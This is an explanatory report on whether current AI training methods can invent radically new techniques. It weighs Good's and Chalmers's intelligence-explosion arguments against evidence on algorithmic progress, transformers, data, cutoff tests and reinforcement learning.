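# Whether current AI methods can produce radically new AI techniques, and what that means for the Singularity

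## Why does the Singularity argument depend on AI inventing new methods?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises rapidly to far above the human level because each generation of machines builds a more capable one. Some writers use the word for any runaway technological change, and others only for a quantity that goes to infinity in finite time. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses it in a sense between these, for an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid, self-feeding rise in machine intelligence that need not reach infinity. Takeoff is the usual word for the period, fast or slow, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

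The Singularity argument needs either a method of building AI that keeps producing gains all the way to the Singularity, or machines that can invent a new method when the old one stops producing them. Suppose a company's machines do AI research about as well as its present engineers. The machines tune the training process, combine known techniques and make the work more efficient, and progress speeds up. Then these improvements run out. Further progress requires a different way to build AI, as it did when people gave up hand-written rules for programs that learn from data. If the machines cannot invent one, self-improvement stalls, perhaps at an impressive level but well short of a Singularity.

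### How present systems improve

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment of text across enormous quantities of it, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right prediction more probable. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. An AI agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run experiments and act on the results. An agent can therefore work on the code that trains the next LLM.

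Developers can improve such systems by using more compute, which means running the same procedure on more or faster chips, or by improving technique, which means changing the procedure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives rough figures for both. Over the past decade, compute per dollar grew about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, grew about threefold a year. Multiplied together and rounded down, the three give a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute", and technique already accounts for a large part of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early LLM, at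 predicting text by a factor of 700.

According to Genewein and colleagues, most of these gains came from many small changes that built on one another, and few came from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design that underlies LLMs. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that steady tinkering will be enough. But the tinkering of recent years built on the transformer, so we cannot tell from it how far tinkering would have gone without that breakthrough.

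### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he wrote, and humans would never need to invent anything again.

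Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that beats people at every intellectual activity, which includes having new ideas about machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument also assumes the first machine makes a second, the second makes a third, and so on. For that to continue, every machine must have something left to improve and the ability to find it. In his paper's abstract, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Of the later ones he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", which assumes that they would devise new principles.

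Real systems are better at some tasks than others. One could outdo every human programmer and still be poor at thinking up new principles. Such a system would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, so his argument would not apply to it, however much useful research it did.

This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term with weak and strong senses. Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes it as an AI system creating a better one, which creates a better one still. Ord applies the term even where humans do almost all the work and where the gains soon taper off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that do much of the work of generating, testing and applying improvements with limited human direction. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires the gains to continue along a sequence of systems,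 each helping to produce the next. Below, the term is used in its weak sense, AI systems helping to make better AI systems. Small examples of this already exist, but they are poor evidence for recursive self-improvement in the strong senses. The meaning of "intelligence explosion" also varies. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and they derive a separate formal condition for progress that keeps speeding up without increases in outside inputs.

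### Chalmers's version, step by step

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that a critic would have to say which step fails. He wrote "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
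2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to continue.

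The second premise, which Chalmers called the extension premise, relies on the idea of an extendible method, meaning a way of making intelligent systems that can easily be improved to make more intelligent ones. If such a method produces the first AI, it follows from the definition that people will soon be able to extend the method and that extending it will yield AI+. The premise therefore depends on whether the method that produces the first AI is extendible, and Chalmers gave two examples of methods that may not be. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation simulates a particular brain in detail on a computer, and past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. He acknowledged that emulated brains on fast hardware might help people find another method that is extendible.

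He was hopeful about machine learning. If a learning algorithm produced AI, he thought, people would probably soon improve the algorithm and extend the learning. But he was writing about learning in general, before LLMs existed, and it is less clear whether his optimism applies to a system that learns mainly by predicting human writing. Some present-day sceptics think pretraining resembles emulation, and that improving it yields a closer imitation of what people already write. Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison, because it can score a model on whether it solves a problem without using a human example.

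In the third premise, AI systems take over from humans the work of designing more intelligent systems. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. Chalmers needed each system to be able to create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself. This follows if gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers named this claim the proportionality thesis and called it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

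An intelligence explosion depends on the gains holding up from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold improvement. In Chalmers's example of failure, the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Every generation still improves on the last, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers does not require the thesis to hold without limit, though, only for some suitable class of systems and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

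He also saw that "intelligence" was a shaky concept to reason about, and he restated the argument for any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. This makes the argument more robust but also exposes a gap, because programming ability might amplify itself for a while without improving other abilities. If the ability to conceive new methods is among those that don't improve, the AI will eventually have no new methods to implement.

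Chalmers came closest to the hidden premise when he considered whether improvement could get stuck. Hill-climbing, or improvement by small steps, can end on a minor peak from which every small step leads down. He answered that intelligence can vary in so many directions that some way up will usually remain, and that designers can also practise "hill-leaping", in which they see a promising region some distance away and jump to it. Inventing a new method is a leap of this kind. People have made such leaps, but the argument must also assume that machines built by present methods could make them. That assumption does not follow from the definition of an extendible method.

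### Objections, and Chalmers's reply

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, and that a series of ever smaller improvements converges on a ceiling. McDermott (2012), in *Theorem (informal statement)*, went further and claimed that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think this is false. But the theorem doesn't settle much, because a system could outdo every human researcher without having fast general solutions to problems of that kind.

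Chalmers replied to McDermott and two dozen other commentators in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He wrote that extendibility is needed only to get from AI to AI+, and that a small, finite amount is enough for that. He did not think that one extendible method was likely to lead all the way to AI++. He expected that more intelligent systems "will come up with new and better methods all the time". This answers McDermott's point about limits by stating outright what Good had assumed. In Chalmers's later version of the argument, getting from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman intelligence depends on machines that invent methods.

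The same reply by Chalmers includes a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so superteachers would train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes that conclusion. Chalmers suggested that ordinary training may never produce a superteacher, and that the limits of pupils' brains would bring diminishing returns. AI design may well avoid both problems, but the form of Good's argument does not guarantee that it will.

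David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenged the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a modest difference in design ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who would design nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that this example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when easy discoveries still remained. In other fields, research has tended to get harder. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad compared research to fishing a pond without restocking it, and argued that AI researchers will also face the growing difficulty because it comes from the shrinking supply of easy discoveries, not from who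 is looking for them.

The fishing argument applies most strongly to work within one approach. A radically new technique is more like finding another pond, and the history of computing includes a few. Thorstad could fairly answer that new approaches also get harder to find. His second objection is stronger here. He noted that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and yet far worse at designing intelligent systems, so the example conflates intelligence with design capacity. If people can have one without the other, so can machines, and rising scores on general tests would then be weak evidence that a system can invent its successor's method.

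### Four claims inside the ceiling scenario

A ceiling, in this context, is a level of capability that a method does not pass however much compute, data or tuning goes into it. "AI will hit a ceiling, so there will be no singularity soon" sounds like a single thought. It contains at least four. The division below is original here and comes from neither Chalmers nor his critics:

1. Current methods have a ceiling.
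2. The ceiling lies below the ability needed to invent new methods.
3. The improvements still available within the current paradigm, the broad approach that the field now works in, are too small to produce a takeoff.
4. People will not soon supply the missing idea themselves.

Suppose current AI methods have a ceiling but can still produce new methods. Humans are a precedent. Biological reproduction is a capped method, and brains have not grown noticeably better in recorded history, yet people invented computers and machine learning. If LLM-based systems stop improving at a level where they can still do what the inventors of the transformer did, the ceiling limits only one generation of systems. Those systems need not be highly capable at everything. Chalmers remarked that the recursive path could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, provided that it could design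 a better one.

If the first two claims are true and the third is false, AI systems cannot invent a new paradigm, but the existing one still allows large gains through cheaper training, cheaper running and better combinations of known parts. Some of these gains have hard limits. Cunningham and colleagues describe a low-level routine that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, so it can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. If enough room for improvement remains, AI could go far past the human level before it reaches the limits of the existing paradigm.

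The fourth claim is that people won't find the new method soon either. Even if AI methods hit a ceiling, human researchers will still be working, with capable machines to run their experiments. Genewein and colleagues list a paradigm change as one of four routes to superintelligence, along with scaling, recursive improvement and large collectives of agents, and they expect that several may run at once. If people find the new method, the ceiling only delays the Singularity. The claim is easy to believe if "soon" means within three years, but very hard to believe if it means within the centuries that Chalmers allowed.

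An early takeoff is ruled out only if all four claims are true, and their joint probability can be low even when each is likely. For illustration, someone who gives the first claim a probability of 70 per cent, and each later claim 70 per cent assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 24 per cent. The probability of an early takeoff would still be lower than the remaining 76 per cent, because compute may run short, returns may diminish even without a ceiling, or governments or companies may decide to stop. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle.

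### One capped system and many fast copies

The third claim is also ambiguous, because a limit on what each system can do does not necessarily limit what many can do together, and software is easy to copy. Ord notes that several recent models of AI progress calculate the total amount of AI research labour by multiplying the available compute by the efficiency of the AI. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers, each no cleverer than before. He calls this a labour explosion, or an efficiency explosion, and warns against mistaking it for an intelligence explosion. Yet its effects might look similar from outside. Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against large human organisations, so a big enough collective of systems might qualify even if each system's abilities are capped.

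Chalmers made the same argument in 2012. He argued that even if human minds are close to the best possible algorithms, speed and numbers alone could produce a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the example requires a very large speedup. The Manhattan Project also spent many of those seconds waiting for factories and physical tests, which faster thinking would not have sped up.

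Whether running many copies of an AI system helps it invent a new method depends on why a single copy fails. If each attempt has one chance in a million of success, a million independent attempts will succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time. If the system cannot form the idea at all, more copies add nothing. Even when success is possible, something has to recognise the one good idea among a million bad ones, which is easy when a quick test exists and hard when the only test is years of further development. The attempts also have to differ, but copies of one model share their training and are very likely to miss the same ideas.

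## What counts as a radically new AI technique?

Whether AI systems can invent new methods depends partly on how new a method has to be. An AI agent that finds a better learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training) has improved on existing practice, but better learning rates are not expected to lead to a Singularity. The move from hand-written rules to learning from data was a much more radical change. Most inventions in AI fall somewhere between these two.

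### Four degrees of novelty

Tuning changes the quantities in a method but keeps all its parts. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large network on less text or a smaller network on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured larger networks. Two years later a DeepMind team working with a model named Chinchilla found that network size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Developers who adopted the newer rule got better models from the same compute without changing the design.

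Recombination joins known parts into a new whole. In a mixture of experts, a small routing network sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, so the network can be very large without needing much computation for each input. The idea dates from 1991, and around 2020 Google researchers built it into large transformers.

A new component does a job that no existing part did. In 2014, neural translation programs compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and they handled long sentences badly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism, now called attention, that gives every input word a new weight for each output word.

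A new paradigm changes what a whole field works on. Until 2012, most computer-vision researchers hand-designed the features, such as edges and textures, that a program used to recognise objects. Then AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features from more than a million labelled photographs, won the field's main contest by a wide margin. Within a few years most of those researchers were designing and training networks instead.

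In this report, a technique is radically new if it opens a new line of progress and nobody can describe it as a tuning or recombination of known components. A method can meet one condition without the other. AlexNet, for example, opened a new line of progress, but it was largely a convolutional network, a design from the 1980s, trained on more data with faster chips.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a similar distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work. In her terms, combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity works inside a "conceptual space", a way of thinking with its own rules, and finds things the rules allow but nobody had produced. Transformational creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas that the old space excluded. Tuning is exploratory and recombination is combinational, while a new paradigm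 requires some transformation. A new component could be exploratory or transformational, depending on whether it fits the existing rules. A method can also be transformational without any new parts because, as Boden pointed out, people can transform a space by dropping a constraint. Geometers did this when they gave up Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

### The transformer as a test case

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The leading language programs of the time were recurrent networks, chiefly the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Each step has to wait for the one before, which wastes chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Most of the transformer's parts were already in use:

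| Part | What it does | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weighs input words by their relevance to the current output | Translation, 2014 |
| Self-attention | Relates the words of one text to each other | Reading and inference tasks, 2016 |
| Encoder and decoder | Split the work of processing the input and writing the output | Translation, 2014 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks trainable | Image recognition, 2015 |
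| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside a layer on a steady scale | Recurrent networks, 2016 |
| Adam | Adjusts the size of each training step separately for every parameter | General training, 2014 |

The attention calculation itself was a slight variant of earlier ones:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each word has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V collect these for the whole text. Multiplying Q by K scores every query against every key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output for each word is the weighted average of the values. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops them from growing so large that one word gets almost all the weight. This division was new, and so was running several attention calculations side by side.

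These additions were modest. The designers' bolder step was to remove recurrence, so that attention alone carried information between words and a chip could process a whole training text at once. This step also had precedents. A 2016 program for comparing pairs of sentences, which shared an author with the transformer paper, worked without recurrence, and a month before the transformer appeared, Facebook researchers had replaced recurrence with convolution in a translation system. On the scale above, the transformer is a recombination with a few small new components. There is a better case for calling it transformational in Boden's terms, because its designers dropped a constraint that most of the field still accepted.

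"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) presented the transformer mainly as a better translation system that took less computation to train. It beat earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on the standard score, which was a strong result but gave little hint of a general-purpose technology. OpenAI trained the first GPT on unlabelled text in 2018 and scaled the approach up to the 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) of GPT-3 in 2020. It became clear only then how far the design would keep improving as developers made it bigger.

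### If every invention is a recombination

The transformer's history supports the well-known objection that every invention is a recombination when examined closely enough. Attention is made of multiplication, exponentials and averages, and any program is a sequence of known instructions. If the objection is right, no radically new technique has ever existed, and an inability to produce one can't limit AI's progress.

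The objection defeats the sceptical argument that LLMs cannot produce the next transformer because they "only recombine" what is in their training data. But inventing is still difficult, because there are far too many combinations to test. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight components from a list of 100, even before deciding how to connect them, and no laboratory can train a network for each. An inventor needs some way to pick the few combinations worth trying.

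If we accept the objection, we can restate the distinction in terms of search. A method is radical, in this weaker sense, if a search that keeps only changes with a quick, measurable benefit would probably miss it, and if it raises the limit on what later tinkering can achieve. This is close to Chalmers's contrast between hill-climbing and hill-leaping. The transformer easily meets the second condition, but it is less clear that it meets the first. It brought a quick benefit in translation, and its larger version trained in three and a half days on eight chips, so a machine that had tried deleting recurrence might well have kept the change. But the machine would still have needed a reason to try, and it could not have told from its test scores how important the change was.

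### How much progress came from a few large ideas

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to data on more than 200 language models to separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from more compute. They estimated that algorithms improved training efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced that gain.

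They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a working system and measure the effect on performance. Using small transformers, they tested normalisation methods, position encodings, optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the network) and other components, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, such as better data, the total stayed under 100, far below 22,000.

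Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the scale. For each design, the prediction error above an irreducible floor fell roughly as a power of compute, C^(−α) for LSTMs and C^(−β) for transformers, with β larger than α. The factor by which switching to transformers reduces the compute needed therefore grows in proportion to C^(1−α/β). The researchers measured a 7.9-fold reduction at an easy target and a 29-fold reduction at a harder one, and they extrapolated to 352-fold at 2023 compute budgets. The switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's contributed a further factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

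Together these factors give a reconstructed gain of about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the researchers divided the credit on a logarithmic scale, on which a tenfold gain is half of a hundredfold one. On this scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the reconstructed gain, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 per cent. Of the full 22,000-fold gain, the transformer's share is about 59 per cent, and a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

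This result conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues that most gains came from many small changes accumulating, but it rests on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap with transformers. Their conclusion that future progress may need fundamentally new architectures also relies on a single architectural change, which is weak evidence for a forecast. The direction of the result is more certain than the percentages, because the transformer's advantage was already growing within the range they measured.

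A large gain need not come from a novel idea. The Chinchilla correction was tuning, but it produced a larger gain than all the smaller component changes combined.

The finding about scale also makes progress harder to measure. By the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, a mixture-of-experts transformer is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. Its advantage over an LSTM, however, grows by about 63 per cent a year as developers spend more on compute, even if nobody has another idea. Measured algorithmic efficiency can therefore rise steadily without a steady supply of inventions, and how fast it rises depends partly on the supply of compute.

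The practical problem for automated research is recognising a good idea. An idea whose benefit grows with scale can look ordinary in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some might even hurt performance at small scale and help only at large scale. An agent that tests thousands of changes on small networks and keeps the ones that work best would discard such ideas. Human researchers can make the same mistake, as Kaplan's team did in 2020, partly because their networks were too small.

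### The case that most progress came from data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came from better training data. He wrote that Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) have practically identical designs, but that Qwen3 performs far better, mainly because its developers trained it on much more material resembling the tasks people care about. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because the usual measure includes improvements in data.

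Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change matters more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest compute budget, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

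These results conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they seem to. The oldest recipe in the comparison comes from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the largest architectural change by design. The recipe gain of 3.7 is consistent with the modest savings Gundlach's team found for later components. The two groups also measured different things. Gundlach's co-author Alex Fogelson stressed that their framework uses prediction error rather than performance on tasks, and that they do not claim that data fills the unexplained gap. Better-chosen data may raise a test score a lot without making a model much better at predicting a fixed body of text.

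Patel and Han also warn that their result does not settle how valuable ideas are. They think design improvements mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, which a measure of compute saved at small scale does not capture. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a 2019 variant of attention that slightly worsened performance but cut memory use enough to make long texts practical.

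If most recent progress did come from data, it came mostly from work near the bottom of the novelty scale. Filtering web pages and measuring the effect has a clear score, and Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could do much of it by experiment. This supports the view that machines could speed up AI research without radical inventions. But the gain may not last, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, and developers can only filter a fixed stock so far. Millidge was more pessimistic. Companies pay experts to write out examples of one skill after another, and he took this as a sign that the models still lack the core of learning that a truly general system would need.

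### Asking a model to make a past discovery

Historical accounting can show how much large ideas mattered, but not whether an LLM could have one. A more direct test is to train a model only on texts from before a certain date and ask it for a later discovery. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports the best-known example, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model with a cutoff of 1911 could discover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked more loosely whether a system could reach relativity from the information Einstein had, and judged that the systems of the time were far from doing so. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it should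 not yet have seen.

Boden distinguished ideas that are new in history from ideas that are new to the mind that has them. A rediscovery could therefore count. A model that derived general relativity from texts available in 1911 would add nothing to physics, but its training method would have produced the kind of leap in question.

Researchers have to train such a model from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments (2026)* points out, telling a present-day LLM to ignore everything after 1911 does not reliably remove what it has learned about later events. Levine and colleagues built talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, from English texts published before 1931. They propose testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation, but do not report trying this. In their nearest result, models given a few examples of Python, a language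 from the 1990s, wrote some correct programs, but only single lines or slight changes to the examples. For instance, a model wrote a program to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus.

Later knowledge also gets into the training text. Talkie could give details of the United Nations and the division of Germany because modern introductions and misdated documents had slipped through the filter. *A Language Model from 1913 (2026)* describes a way to check for this by asking a model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff reveal a leak. But a model may fail to recall something it has read, so passing the check does not prove that the training text was free of later knowledge.

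In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment by making existing models forget known algorithms. For each of 20 classic algorithms, they used reinforcement learning to train a model not to reveal it. They then gave the model a programming problem that required an equally fast solution, and let it run code and revise its attempts. Without hints, there were 9 algorithms that none of the three models tested ever recovered. The models did recover Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, but not Strassen's method for multiplying grids of numbers, which depends on a far less obvious trick. With step-by-step hints, one model produced Strassen's method in 88 per cent of attempts, so it could write the program once it had the idea.

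Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on inventive ability, because the models may retain some of the knowledge they were trained to forget. The problem statements also specified how fast the answer had to be, which the original inventors were not told. But inventive ability could still exceed the bound, because training a model to avoid a subject may also damage its reasoning about that subject. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids the damage by restating known discoveries as puzzles without their usual vocabulary, but a model may still recognise the problem.

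Passing a well-run cutoff test would be strong evidence against the view that LLMs can only imitate ideas in their training text. The examiners would have to keep later text out of the training data and hints out of the question, since asking for a theory in which matter curves spacetime gives away most of the answer. Einstein published the equivalence principle, the starting point of general relativity, in 1907, so a model with a 1911 cutoff would already have part of the theory. Examiners could recognise a correct theory at once, because general relativity explains a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. New ideas in AI can rarely be checked against an existing measurement in this way.

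Failure would be harder to interpret, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity, and because historical models are weak for ordinary reasons. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventionally scanned text was 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that some cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that failure would have a deeper cause, because LLMs lack a mechanism for forming new explanatory hypotheses, and general relativity came from a leap made when observations were scarce. Failures would support him only if they recurred across many discoveries, in models that could solve the ordinary problems of their period, and especially where data were scarce.

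A version of the test closer to the question of whether machines can improve AI would train a model only on data from up to the end of 2016 and ask it for a replacement for the LSTM. Plenty of digital text is available from that period, and researchers could train whatever design the model proposed. Based on measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer would need roughly one-eighth as much compute as an LSTM, even in small runs. The test would be lenient because nearly all of the transformer's parts had already been published. A system that repeatedly failed it would be struggling to recombine existing ideas, let alone invent radically new ones.

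## Why might current training methods have a ceiling?

Researchers can use a cutoff test to look for a limit by experiment. Sceptics also try to infer one from how developers train AI systems. They make five arguments, each about a different part of the training process, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Human text as a limit

In pretraining, a model scores best when its predictions match the distribution of human writing, including the errors. If 30 per cent of the people who write about a physics problem get it wrong, the ideal predictor also gets it wrong 30 per cent of the time. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for knowing more than the writers did, so the model's ability might level off near the human level.

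However, predicting a text can be harder than writing it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factor each product to predict the numbers that follow it. Training would reward a model for doing this, but that doesn't mean the model can learn to do it, and no LLM can factor the products of very large primes.

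Training on the work of many people can also make a model better than any one of them. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer only on chess games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when they made it favour its most probable moves. This works something like a majority vote, which cancels out many mistakes because weak players make different ones. But a vote cannot produce a good move that none of the players considered, and inventing a radically new technique is more like finding such a move.

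Reinforcement learning (RL) can work without human examples. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It used no human games, played itself millions of times, and beat earlier versions that had already defeated the best human players. It could learn from the start because the rules of Go determine who wins, and a beginner playing another beginner wins about half the time. By contrast, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that an untrained language model has so many possible outputs that it would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore first train language models to imitate human text, so whether that text limits the models depends on how far RL can then take them.

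### Does reinforcement learning only make models more reliable?

Many researchers suspect that RL only makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, an effect they call sharpening. They test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

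A base model (one that has had only pretraining) might solve each of ten test problems in 5 per cent of attempts. Its pass@1 would be 5 per cent and its pass@100 would be 99.4 per cent. If RL then turned it into a model that always solved six of the problems and never solved the other four, its pass@1 would rise to 60 per cent and its pass@100 would fall to 60 per cent. The trained model would be much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it could solve fewer of the problems.

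Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's with 128 attempts per problem. Tests on code and visual problems gave similar results. On a set of competition questions, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

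Distillation trains a model on the worked answers of a stronger one. The distilled model that Yue's team tested beat its base model at every k, so the network could learn new patterns that RL had not found. But distillation cannot help the most advanced model, because no stronger model exists to supply the answers.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) attributes the limit to how GRPO, a common RL algorithm, scores answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight answers per group, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would get a useful signal from about one group in 1,250.

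Several groups have replied that RL can do more under better conditions. In 2025 Nvidia researchers published ProRL, a recipe for much longer training. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as puzzles with letters laid out in two dimensions.

Sun's team then built a cleaner test by turning Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots, into a programming language that could not have been in any model's training data. They chose a family of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model never solved in 128 attempts. Ordinary RL failed, as Cai's account predicts. They then tried giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1 per cent of the programs passed every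 test. Then the model found the key strategy, and its success rate climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

This result refutes the claim that RL can never teach a model to solve what it could not solve before, but it does not show that RL produces radical ideas. Sun and colleagues sorted their later problems by Boden's categories and found that trained models did fairly well on harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but mostly failed when a problem needed an unconventional approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports much the same in mathematics, with accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. The evidence for recombination is better. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models learned to build a target number from given numbers and then reused parts of their solutions in arrangements that did not appear in training.

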